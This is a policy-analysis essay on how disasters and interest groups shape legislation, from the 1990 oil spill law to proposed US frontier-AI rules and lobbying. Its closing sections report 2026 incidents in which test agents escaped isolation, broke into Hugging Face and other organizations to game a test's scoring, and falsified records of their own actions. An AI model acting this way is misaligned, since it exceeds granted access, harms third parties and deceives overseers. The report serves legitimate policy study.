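Two months later both chambers approved the final text unanimously, according to *1990*, an account by Alyeska Pipeline, the company that runs the Alaskan pipeline. The oil companies lost on both points, as the act required double hulls and let states keep stricter liability rules. It also raised the cap on a large tanker's liability to $1,200 per gross ton (Environment Hawai'i's *Congress Gets Tough On Spillers*), from $150 under the 1978 law. For a tanker of 100,000 gross tons, the cap rose from $15 million to $120 million. But the first two years of cleanup after the Exxon Valdez cost more than $2 billion, so the cap still gave the industry a good deal of protection.

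The act might have passed in a weaker form without the spill, since the tax was in place and the administration no longer objected. But seven Congresses in a row had failed to pass it, and it's hard to see what else would have pushed the eighth past the fight over preemption. Mulkern (2010), in *How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill?*, describes Democrats, Republicans, industry and environmental groups as united on the need for legislation in 1989. The spill therefore helped overcome a dispute about terms, which is easier than overcoming an industry that wants no law at all, so we should be careful about generalizing from this case.

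### Conditions under which an event leads to law

The theories and the oil-spill case together suggest six conditions for a sudden event to lead to legislation. These conditions are useful for prediction only if we can check each one soon after the event, before anyone knows whether a law will follow.

| Condition | What to check | Exxon Valdez |
|---|---|---|
| Visible victims | Can the public see the harm, and is it close to home? | Oiled animals and beaches in Alaska |
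| Agreed cause | Do both parties give roughly the same account? | A loaded tanker hit a reef |
| Identifiable party responsible | Is there an organization that a law could reach? | Exxon |
| Drafted remedy | Did a bill exist before the event? | H.R. 1465, and its predecessors since 1975 |
| Organized advocates | Were legislators and groups already working for it? | Jones, Mitchell, environmental groups |
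| Short delay | Do the main votes come while people still care? | Senate vote in 133 days, signature in 512 |

None of these conditions is enough by itself. The drafted remedy and its advocates were both around for 14 years without the remedy becoming law. People can prepare those two conditions in advance, which may be why Kingdon's theory appeals so much to campaigners. The first three depend mostly on events.

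New accidents kept renewing public attention during the nearly 17 months (512 days) between the Exxon Valdez spill and the resulting law, when Downs would expect attention to fade. Within months of the Alaskan spill, Jones could also point to spills in Narragansett Bay, the Delaware River and the Houston Ship Channel, and the Mega Borg accident followed. After the Argo Merchant spill, by contrast, the Senate took almost 22 months to pass a bill, which left no time to reconcile it with the House version. A series of smaller events may therefore help a bill more than one large event, if the public sees them as similar.

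The condition about the cause deserves more weight than it usually gets. People argued about the captain, the crew and the Coast Guard, but nobody could plausibly deny that the tanker had spilled the oil. When the basic facts are in dispute, each side can use the same event to support the policy it already wanted. Congress then has no agreement on how to respond, despite plenty of attention to the event.

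### Objections

Policy windows are much easier to recognize afterward. If a law passes, we say a window was open, and if nothing passes, we can say there was no window or nobody used it in time. Cairney and Zahariadis write that many windows open and most close before anyone exploits them. That may well be true, but the theory fits every outcome unless an analyst has some evidence of an open window other than the law itself, such as a jump in hearings or news coverage, or a shift in poll answers.

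Choosing cases by their outcome causes a similar problem. *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, an article in a legal journal, describes a pattern of crisis followed by legislation. Love Canal led to Superfund, the 1984 chemical disaster in Bhopal, India, led to a right-to-know law, and the Exxon Valdez oil spill led to the Oil Pollution Act. All three examples were chosen by starting from a law and looking back for a disaster. Suppose that 50 disasters happen, five of them lead to laws, and no such law passes without a disaster. Someone who started from the laws would find a disaster behind every one, even though only 10% of disasters led to a law. A forecaster who has just seen a disaster needs to know the share of disasters that lead to laws, which can't be calculated from a list of famous laws.

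Another oil spill is the hardest case to explain with the six conditions. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and the well released more than ten times as much oil into the Gulf of Mexico as the Exxon Valdez had lost. The victims were visible, BP was the obvious company to blame, and environmental groups were better organized than in 1989. The House passed a bill that July. In August, Mulkern compared Congress's struggle over a response with the 18 months that, by her count, the 1990 act had taken. The Senate never passed a comprehensive bill. In 2012 Congress directed most of the water pollution penalties from the spill to the Gulf states. This helped the region but did little to change drilling rules.

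The 1990 act already gave victims a way to claim compensation, BP agreed to set aside $20 billion, and the administration reorganized the agency that oversaw offshore drilling. Part of the explanation may be that these measures made a new statute seem less urgent. If so, the list needs a seventh condition, that no existing law or agency can plausibly deal with the problem. I am unsure about this condition because it rests on a single case, and one can always add a condition to explain an exception after the fact.

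Even when an event produces a law, the law may do little. Birkland (2009) observes that disasters create domestic pressure to "do something", and legislators can relieve that pressure with a statute that mostly states intentions. The 1970 oil law, which followed the Torrey Canyon and Santa Barbara spills of the late 1960s, declared that no oil should be discharged into American waters. It also authorized a $35 million cleanup fund, but according to Jones, the fund never held more than about $24 million, and it held $7.3 million in June 1989, during the Alaskan cleanup.

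The law that followed Bhopal is a less clear-cut example. It requires American facilities to report the hazardous chemicals they store and release, and local officials to plan for accidents, but it does not limit the chemicals themselves. The reports have some effect because companies dislike appearing near the top of a public list of polluters. Still, after a gas leak had killed thousands of people, the public might have expected Congress to do more.

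## When voters prevail over organized industry

A federal law on frontier AI would put most of its costs on a handful of companies, which would study every clause, while most voters would not. Political scientists broadly agree on why an industry starts with an advantage in such a contest but disagree about how often it wins.

### Why small groups usually win

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation of why a small industry can defeat a much larger public. Suppose a rule would be worth $20 a year to each of 100 million adults and would cost each of five companies $100 million a year. The public would gain $2 billion a year, four times what the companies would lose. But each adult gets the $20 whether or not she campaigns for the rule, and her own letter or donation will hardly change the outcome, so she does better to leave the work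 to others, which economists call free riding. The companies are a concentrated interest, a small group with a strong reason to organize, because each has $100 million a year at stake and can easily see whether the others are contributing.

Olson thought large groups organize mainly when they can offer members something outsiders don't get, such as a professional journal or a union's protection at work. AI safety campaigners have little like this to offer, and the benefit they promise, a lower chance of catastrophe, is invisible. But Olson underestimated how many people give money out of conviction. American environmental groups grew quickly soon after he wrote, and donors with no financial stake now fund AI safety groups.

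The political scientist James Q. Wilson pointed out that an industry doesn't always bear the costs of regulation, and sometimes it is the one that benefits. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) he sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many:

| Type of politics | Who gains | Who pays | Example | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | A few | Many | Federal control of airline fares before 1978 | The industry quietly gets what it wants |
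| Entrepreneurial | Many | A few | The 1966 car safety law | Nothing passes until someone arouses the public |
| Interest-group | A few | A few | Labor law | The two sides bargain, and the public mostly ignores it |
| Majoritarian | Many | Many | The Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 | It passes if most people think it worth the cost |

### Where frontier AI rules fit

Rules for frontier developers look like entrepreneurial politics, because the duties fall on perhaps half a dozen companies and everyone benefits if the rules prevent a disaster. If so, a law depends on someone who can do for AI what Ralph Nader did for car safety in 1965 and 1966. His book on dangerous cars, and the news that General Motors had hired detectives to investigate him, turned a technical subject into a national scandal.

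Companies and their critics both dispute this placement. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, argues in effect that everyone bears the cost of state AI laws. Its chief economist estimated that overriding those laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, and Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. If state rules slowed adoption that much, the politics would be majoritarian, and voters would have to weigh safety against growth. But the estimate depends on the association's assumptions about adoption and productivity, and it covers all state AI laws, not just the few on frontier models.

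Some critics suspect client politics instead, arguing that large developers welcome rules because smaller rivals can't afford to comply. That worry is reasonable for licensing, but it fits existing state laws poorly because they spare smaller developers the heavier duties. A third possibility is interest-group politics, with organized groups now on both sides as safety organizations, unions and some AI companies face other AI companies.

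The answer also depends on the clause. A duty to report accidents burdens a few companies and helps the public, while a clause that overrides state laws helps the same companies and weakens protection for everyone. Congress may well put both in one bill, so the industry could oppose the first and lobby hard for the second.

### What reverses the advantage

E. E. Schattschneider argued in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that the result of a political fight depends on how many people join it. The side that is winning in private wants to keep others out, while the losing side has reason to bring them in. Most bystanders have no fixed loyalty, so a company that controls a committee hearing can't count on controlling a national debate.

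He thought that keeping a dispute local was one way to keep it small. AI companies have instead pressed for a single national rule, because several states were passing laws and Congress wasn't. A federal standard would replace fifty possible contests with one in Congress, where a bill is easiest to block.

Corporate managers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan so often got the takeover rules they preferred, whichever party governed. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) argues that this happened because voters paid no attention to those rules. Managers knew more about the subject than legislators and journalists did, and they had seats on the expert committees that did much of the rulemaking. These advantages matter less once voters care about an issue, because legislators who would otherwise defer to industry experts have to answer for their votes. Managers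 had far less control over policy on executive pay, which did anger voters.

AI companies have the same advantage in expertise, perhaps to an unusual degree, because much of what anyone knows about a new model comes from the company that trained it. Culpepper's argument therefore implies that rules for frontier AI will favor developers as long as few people follow the issue.

Mark Smith's *American Business and Political Power* (2000) examines 2,364 issues over four decades on which the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest general business lobby, took a position. Smith treated these as issues that united business, and compared the Chamber's success each year with public opinion and the makeup of Congress. Although united on these issues, business did well only when the public was friendly to it and voters had elected sympathetic legislators. Issues that unite all of business, such as labor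 law or taxes, tend to be large, partisan and well publicized, so legislators pay attention to voters on them. Lobbyists matter more on narrow questions that affect one industry.

This offers reformers only limited comfort. Smith measured how often the Chamber won, and the Chamber may choose to speak up when it expects to win. Business can also shape public opinion through advertising and think tanks, in which case lawmakers who follow the public are also following business.

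### Studies of whose preferences become policy

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published the best-known statistical test in 2014. They used 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favored a specific change in federal policy. For each question, they estimated support among people at the 50th and 90th income percentiles and recorded which of 43 prominent interest groups favored or opposed the change. Then they checked whether the government adopted it within four years.

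Gilens and Page found that the preferences of average citizens, the affluent and interest groups each predicted policy outcomes when considered alone. When they put all three into one model, the coefficient for average citizens fell to 0.03, against 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. With the other two groups held neutral, a proposal had about a 30% chance of adoption whether few or most average citizens wanted it. The chance was 16% when five interest groups strongly opposed a proposal and none supported it, and 47% when groups strongly favored it. Many journalists read the result as proof that America is an oligarchy.

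Bashir (2015) argued that the model could hardly separate the influence of middle-income and affluent people because their opinions were so alike (a correlation of 0.94 before correction for survey error and 0.78 after). He simulated data with the same properties in which middle-income people had a real influence of about 0.4, then ran the same kind of regression. In more than 20% of trials, the estimated influence was essentially zero. He also noted that the original model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, so much besides these groups' preferences affects what passes.

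In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien counted how often each income group got its way in the same data. Majorities of the two groups agreed on 89.6% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The affluent were more successful at getting new policies adopted, as 37% of the changes that only they favored went through, compared with 26% of those that only the middle favored.

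The political scientist Peter Enns argued that middle-income people usually get about what they would get if politicians listened to them. Gilens defended his reading in a reply. Enns (2015) answered in *Reconsidering the Middle* that treating middle-income people as well as the affluent on the policies in dispute would have changed only about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004.

Eleven years later, Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, reexamined another test that Gilens had used, which kept only the proposals where support among rich and poor differed by more than ten points. Within this set, the proposals that the rich liked better passed more often overall and, by construction, had lower support among the poor. Among the proposals the rich liked better, and also among those the poor liked better, more support from the poor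 went with a higher chance of adoption. But pooling the two groups flattens this relationship, because many proposals with low support among the poor passed and many with high support failed. This effect is known as Simpson's paradox.

Enns's simulations show that, once the error is corrected, the data would look much the same if politicians heeded only one income group. He concludes that these surveys can't settle which income groups politicians heed, and he doesn't claim to have proved that they heed the poor.

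For AI, the more useful comparison is between the public as a whole and organized business, because their positions differ enough for their influence to be estimated separately. Enns estimates coefficients of 3.11 for public opinion, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for membership groups such as unions, with each variable running from 0 to 1. The first two are not statistically different. Taken at face value, a shift in public support across about three-quarters of its range would offset business groups moving from full support to full opposition (2.37 ÷ 3.11 ≈ 0.76). Enns cautions that nobody can know whether this is the true model. The coefficients also show only association, so some of the apparent influence of public opinion may come from something else, such as a president who persuades both the public and Congress.

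I therefore put little weight on the claim that the public has no influence, and more on what the studies share. The government often fails to change policy even when people clearly want it to. Bashir found that proposals with at least 80% support among middle-income Americans passed only 47% of the time. Interest groups also oppose change more often than they favor it. Of the 1,357 proposals on which at least one group took a side, most groups opposed change in 55% of cases and favored it in 36%.

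### How much salience helps

Few of these studies measure salience directly. *Affluence and influence* (Gilens, 2012) reports that Alan Monroe compared public preferences with later government action and found only a modest match, but a better one on issues the public considered important. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro had found the same pattern.

Paul Burstein's 2003 review of published studies reached a similar conclusion. Public opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the tests he examined. The effect was stronger on salient issues and mostly persisted when researchers accounted for organized groups. But scholars, like pollsters, tend to study issues people have heard of, so the average study probably overstates how much opinion matters on obscure issues.

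In 2012, Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated public opinion in each American state on 39 policies, from abortion to health care and education, and compared it with state law. States with more support for a policy were much more likely to have it, but the law matched the majority's view only about half the time. Salience, term limits and the professionalism of the legislature were among the strongest influences on whether the law matched majority opinion. Interest groups had more effect on whether mismatched laws leaned left or right than on how often mismatches occurred. But many of the 39 policies were social issues where no single industry would bear the cost, so these results may overstate the public's chances against frontier developers.

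Partisanship may also affect whether voters prevail. In *The Party or the Purse?*, Lax, Phillips and Zelizer (2019) studied 49 Senate votes from 2001 to 2015 and concluded that earlier work had overstated the influence of the affluent and paid too little attention to partisanship. Partisan pressure is probably weaker on AI, where about half of adults side with neither party.

### What AI companies spend and ask for

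In 2025, Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from work related to AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). That figure covers all clients and all AI issues, from copyright to defense contracts. Companies also report their own lobbying spending each quarter. The table below draws on Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

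| Company | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 | Subjects include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.8 million | $5.9 million | AI, content moderation, privacy, digital taxes (2025) |
| Apple | $2.5 million | $3.1 million | Children's online safety, tariffs, intellectual property |
| Nvidia | Under $2 million | $2.15 million | Export controls, 6G networks, competition policy |
| Anthropic | About $1 million at most | $2.11 million | Export controls, children's online safety, data center power costs |
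| OpenAI | $1 million or less | $1.53 million | Cybersecurity tests of frontier models, safety oversight, antitrust, copyright |

The two specialist developers together spent $3.64 million on lobbying in the latest quarter, well below Meta alone, but their spending is growing fast. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Anthropic had spent more by the end of June than in all of 2025. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from POGO, a group that monitors government, gives a third-quarter total of about $7.5 million for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI, against $5.79 million in the companies' own filings. Infobae attributes the gap to differences in accounting, so it is safer to compare each company with its own past than with the others.

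It is uncertain how much influence industry spending buys. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues before Congress and found only a modest tendency for the side with more resources to win. An organization that wants nothing to happen can win with little spending, because most bills die anyway. This helps AI developers when a bill would impose requirements on them, but it works against them when they want Congress to override state laws, which requires a new statute. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

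Lobbying reports list the subjects a company lobbied on but not its position. Brendan Steinhauser, who campaigns for regulation as head of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but POGO notes that some companies favor more oversight. Positions are easier to see on particular bills. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, while CCIA opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI law. In May 2026 CCIA asked the governor to veto SB 5, arguing that it would fragment regulation, but he signed it.

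Some policies that companies request would also benefit them directly. OpenAI lobbied for antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Developers might need this to warn each other about dangerous behavior in their models or to agree to slow development, but a loosely written exemption could also cover agreements that harm customers.

An endorsement mainly shows that a company finds a rule acceptable, and OpenAI may already do most of what Illinois requires. It doesn't show that developers would accept a regulator with the power to stop a release.

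### A divided industry

The split among AI companies extends from lobbying to elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes two rival networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. OpenAI's president and investors back one network, and Anthropic's chief executive backs the other.

By Olson's logic, a split among developers should make a law easier to pass, because part of the concentrated interest is no longer blocking it. The split also weakens the advantage Culpepper describes. When one developer tells a committee that a safety test is impossible and another is already running it, legislators have less reason to defer to either.

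Smith's findings point partly the other way. Issues that split business are usually narrow and poorly publicized, and lobbyists have the most influence on such issues. Legislators can pass a law that the friendlier companies support and the others tolerate, and say they have regulated AI. The Illinois law fits this description fairly well. So a divided industry probably makes a modest law more likely but does little to raise the chance of a strict one.

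A strict bill could also reunite the companies. If Congress proposed that a government office approve every frontier model before release, Anthropic and OpenAI might still disagree, but chipmakers, cloud providers and the large technology companies would have more reason to join the opposition than they have had over requirements to publish safety frameworks. Smith's work suggests that the public could still win such a fight, because it would attract wide attention. Winning would require far more voters who care about AI than there are now.

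### Who writes the details

The strongest objection to optimism about salience is that industry still writes the law that public attention produces. Voters notice that a bill has passed, but not how it defines an "incident". On this view, a surge of attention may even help the companies, since a weak statute satisfies the public and makes a stronger one less likely.

The statistical studies can't test this. Gilens recorded whether the government adopted each proposal. Branham and colleagues explain that he dropped 84 of the 1,863 questions because the government had adopted the policy only in part. These partial adoptions are the cases that matter here. A law that passed with severely weakened penalties could also count as a full victory for the public.

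The evidence from past cases is mixed. The cut to the RAISE Act's fines after it passed fits the objection. In 1966, carmakers got Congress to leave criminal penalties out of the car safety act and to cap civil fines at $400,000 for a related series of violations. But they lost on the main question, because the act, which passed unanimously, gave a federal agency power to set safety standards for every new car. The first standards took effect within two years.

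The Oil Pollution Act is harder to reconcile with the objection, since the oil companies lost on both double hulls and stricter state laws. But the industry was not the only party paying attention to those provisions. Anyone can understand a second layer of steel, and state governments had their own reasons to defend their laws. Most of an AI statute would not get that kind of outside attention.

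Developers probably have their best chance of shaping the law in the clauses that get little outside attention. Hardly anyone beyond the companies and a few specialist groups will follow the computing threshold, the definition of a reportable incident, or how independent an auditor has to be. State attorneys general and governors will watch preemption of state law closely, and newspapers can report the size of a fine.

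The FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill on frontier developers, is an early test of whether voters can prevail over the industry. As introduced in July 2026, it would have barred states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, after the midterms, its Democratic co-sponsor Lori Trahan published a summary under which more protective state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast. The industry was losing ground on the clause that states care about most. By late November the full text was not yet public, so outsiders couldn't tell whether or how the definitions had changed.

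## AI accidents and attacks as triggers

The AI disasters most likely to produce a law are probably not the most likely to produce one that binds frontier developers. When people die or lose power, Congress tends to regulate whoever ran the laboratory, the grid or the product. When AI agents escape their developer's control, the developer is clearly responsible, but people outside the industry may see no damage. Several such escapes became public in 2026, and the official response is a first test of advocates' and skeptics' predictions.

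### Five possible disasters

The conditions for a focusing event suggest four questions about each disaster: whether the public could see the victims, whether people would agree on the cause, whether they could name a responsible company, and whether anyone had already drafted a remedy. A fifth question is whether that remedy would bind frontier developers.

An attacker who made a pathogen with the help of an AI model would leave visible victims within days or weeks. Investigators would need much longer to establish the model's role, because they would have to find the attacker, recover his exchanges with the model and judge whether he could have managed without it. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to newsrooms and Senate offices, and five people died. The FBI took almost seven years to name the government scientist it held responsible. Congress had already tightened controls on laboratories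 holding dangerous pathogens, through a law President George W. Bush signed in June 2002.

After an AI-assisted biological attack, Congress would probably start by regulating laboratories and companies that sell synthetic DNA. A 2023 bill would have required those companies to screen their orders. Frontier developers would come under pressure if the attacker's chat records became public and showed that a commercial model had helped with the attack. If the attacker had run a freely downloadable model on their own computer, there might be no records, and the developer might be in another country.

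An outage in power, finance or transport would affect far more people, but most of the blame would fall on whoever ran the failed system. In August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity, partly because a software bug had silenced the alarms in an Ohio utility's control room. The law that followed in 2005 let federal regulators enforce reliability standards on the companies that run the grid, but not on the makers of their software.

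Attacks on utilities would probably lead to similar laws. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos described an attempted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI system directed the attacker. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette asked Congress for better information-sharing and a clearer federal contact for utilities under attack. Neither measure would impose a duty on the company whose model the attacker used.

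A market crash could involve AI in two ways. Trading software could cause one, as automated trading helped do on May 6, 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered most of the loss. Regulators responded with new trading halts, and people still argue about the cause. Alternatively, the shares of AI companies could collapse. Savers would lose money, and Congress would probably turn to investor protection or a rescue. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after its chief executive resigned in November 2026, according to Lau and colleagues. Lawmakers then wanted tighter control of chip exports.

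Deaths tied to consumer chatbots come closest to meeting all the conditions for a law. In September 2025, parents who blamed chatbots for their children's suicides testified before a Senate subcommittee. A month later, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to keep AI companions away from minors, and California enacted its own law on companion chatbots. Legislators acted even though the companies dispute in court that their products caused the deaths. These measures cover some frontier developers, but only as sellers of chatbots. A company could add age checks and crisis hotlines without changing how it trains or tests its next model.

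An AI system that acts outside its developer's control most directly raises the question of whether to regulate frontier AI. No attacker or utility shares the blame, and legislators have already drafted bills aimed at developers. But the harm may be limited to unauthorized access to another company's computers.

| Disaster | Visible victims | Agreed cause | Identifiable company | Drafted remedy | Would the law bind frontier developers? |
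|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted biological attack | Yes | The disease, yes; the model's role, slowly | Only if chat records survive | Yes, mainly for laboratories and DNA makers | Partly, and probably later |
| Outage of power, finance or transport | Yes | Often disputed at first | Usually the operator or a contractor | Yes, within each sector | Unlikely |
| AI system outside its developer's control | Few, unless someone is hurt | Yes, if the developer discloses enough | Yes | Yes | Yes |
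| Market crash | Yes, but losses spread widely | Disputed, sometimes for years | Rarely | Trading limits and investor protection | Very unlikely |
| Deaths tied to chatbots | Yes, individuals with names and families | Disputed in court | Yes | Yes | Yes, as sellers of chatbots |

The entries in this table are judgments, and a real event could combine two rows. If agents escaped from a developer's test and cut off a city's electricity, the public would see the victims and know which company to blame. That would put more pressure on Congress to pass binding rules for frontier developers than an event from any single row.

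### The dispute over warning shots

A warning shot is an AI incident short of catastrophe that shows people what a larger one could be like. Many people who fear an AI catastrophe have hoped that a warning shot would make governments act in time. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superhuman AI, argued against relying on this in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022). His evidence was the response to Covid.

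In early 2021 Soares had urged effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, to push for better policy on biological risks as practice for AI. The pandemic had killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. An obvious target was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more infectious or dangerous to study them. Governments pay for much of this research, and by Soares's account only a handful of researchers wanted to continue it. He judged that campaigners had still achieved "approximately nothing". AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. He reasoned that if governments couldn't stop the pathogen research after a pandemic, they would not restrain AI after a lesser accident.

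Soares considered two reasons for hope. One was that AI might need only small government interventions, an argument he said he didn't really understand. The other was that governments listen to senior advisers, so people who take the risks seriously might have more influence by the time of an AI crisis. He had some sympathy for this idea, but thought its supporters had to explain why good advice would matter so much more in 2041 than it did in 2021.

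Readers who disagreed listed threats on which governments had acted forcefully, including the September 11 attacks, the Y2K bug and Soviet weapons, which the United States paid to secure and dismantle through the Nunn-Lugar program. One reader thought the response depended on whether a threat affected decision-makers personally, whether the harm came all at once, and whether options for a response already existed. Another quoted the argument that a government can be good at a hard task and bad at an easier one, so the response to Covid is only one example. A defender of Soares replied that AI was harder than anything governments had dealt with, so even their best past performance would not be enough.

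Congress had dropped $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from President Biden's Build Back Better plan, and a commenter in the discussion concluded that advocates had paid too little attention to grassroots support. Living through a pandemic evidently hadn't made members of Congress fear losing votes over preparedness.

Covid is also a weak test of how governments respond to a clear accident. The victims were visible, but scientists and politicians disagreed about whether the virus came from animals or a laboratory. Congress couldn't regulate a laboratory in China, and no bill to ban the risky research was close to passing. If a US AI company admitted that its system had caused an accident, the cause would be clear and Congress could regulate the company, though it might still have no bill close to passing.

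Later events weaken Soares's evidence but don't overturn it. In December 2022 Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness. In May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research. The belief, common among Republicans, that the virus had leaked from a Chinese laboratory contributed a good deal to the order. The order works by withholding federal funding, which wouldn't work against AI companies financed by private investors.

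*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a different reason to doubt warning shots, arguing that most of their effect comes from preparation. Its author reports thinking for years about what certain AI abilities would mean, so that a first conversation with a talking computer was enough to change the author's expectations. The post argues that several earlier incidents had little effect without that groundwork because even experts disagreed about what was happening. A reader added an objection by the essayist Gwern, who wrote after Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically in 2023 that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Gwern's reasoning was that nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, by definition, so others can dismiss it as a bug that is easy to fix.

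*Preparing for a warning shot* is more hopeful that a warning will come. Early writers on AI safety often assumed that a system would seem fine until it was too late to stop it. The post argues that this is less likely now because AI abilities have developed unevenly and takeoff, the final acceleration toward superhuman AI, looks slower. It therefore recommends planning for ambiguous incidents, which it says almost nobody does. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* tries to define an unambiguous one. An AI system would have to show impressive technical ability while clearly subverting security measures in an attempt to escape. Occasionally writing insecure code or discussing escape when prompted wouldn't be enough.

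These writers disagree with Soares mainly about whether preparation can compensate for governments' weaknesses. None of them can rule out that an accident that dramatically displayed AI's power would persuade a government that it needs more of the technology rather than tighter regulation, especially if a rival country might get it first.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment it meant to isolate from the internet. It launched about 10,000 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. About 1,200 of them joined a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorized, and about 700 of those then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave these figures to the Senate, according to Liu. He said the agents had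 found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it.

OpenAI disclosed the break-in in late July. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, then spent six days at the company, and METR published their findings on August 26. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had successfully falsified some records of their own actions, though on a small scale. METR did not establish when OpenAI first knew. Senator Hawley opened an inquiry and accused the company of letting the test continue after it had seen the agents misbehave. He also objected that the researchers had been unable to query the model responsible for 95% of the attack activity.

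Anadolu Agency reported that on July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organizations during tests the company had misconfigured. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* reports that Meta also disclosed breaches by its agents. OpenAI's agents had used more than ten other websites for unauthorized communication.

The Hugging Face break-in was more serious than any of the weak warning shots in *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, but it doesn't quite meet the post's standard for a clear one. The agents showed great technical ability and got past security measures, apparently to get a better test score, which makes it easier to see the incident as large-scale cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI testing organization Apollo Research, told the Senate, "These are our warning shots." Someone who trusts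 the companies could reply that they found the problem, reported it and let outsiders examine it.

Even the New York and Illinois laws might not have covered the break-in. They require a loss of control to be reported only if it causes death or injury, and none of the accounts mentions either. The agents' attempts to hide what they had done might still count as reportable deception.

### What the incidents changed

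Companies responded before any government did. Axios reported on August 18 that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. According to the Associated Press, the company paused training of its latest models in late September after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites, and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. These pauses probably cost OpenAI more than any fine under the new state laws would have. But no law required them, and OpenAI alone decided when its safeguards were good enough.

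Hawley sent OpenAI a letter with 16 detailed questions on September 9, and Blumenthal wrote separately. The break-in only partly explains the timing. That same week, two researchers published widely shared warnings that Anthropic and OpenAI were developing AI recklessly and that it could wipe out humanity within a decade. Hawley cited such warnings to support his inquiry (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). We can't tell how much attention the incident would have received in September without them.

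At almost the same time, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation", according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. The company wanted testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting. OpenAI may have asked for regulation because the incidents had made it harder for developers to oppose openly, or because it wanted to influence a law it now thought likely, but the request alone doesn't show which.

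At his subcommittee's September 30 hearing, Hawley asked why developers shouldn't pay for damage their systems cause, as other manufacturers do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to testify. Several senators agreed that companies should report more, but they split over whether stricter rules would help China. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps.

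The witnesses also did not think existing law was enough. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, thought negligence, product-liability and consumer-protection claims might apply to the break-in, but he expected years of confusing court decisions. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, Liu reports. The group wants an injunction to stop the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. If the suit succeeds, some legislators may conclude that courts can handle such cases. The 1990 oil law may have similarly made new legislation seem less urgent after Deepwater Horizon.

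On September 29 the White House announced its accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding", but Blumenthal pointed out that companies could stop being morally bound. Axios had reported about two weeks earlier that Trump had rejected AI guardrails, so the incidents and the warnings apparently moved him somewhat, though toward a form of oversight he had already chosen in the spring.

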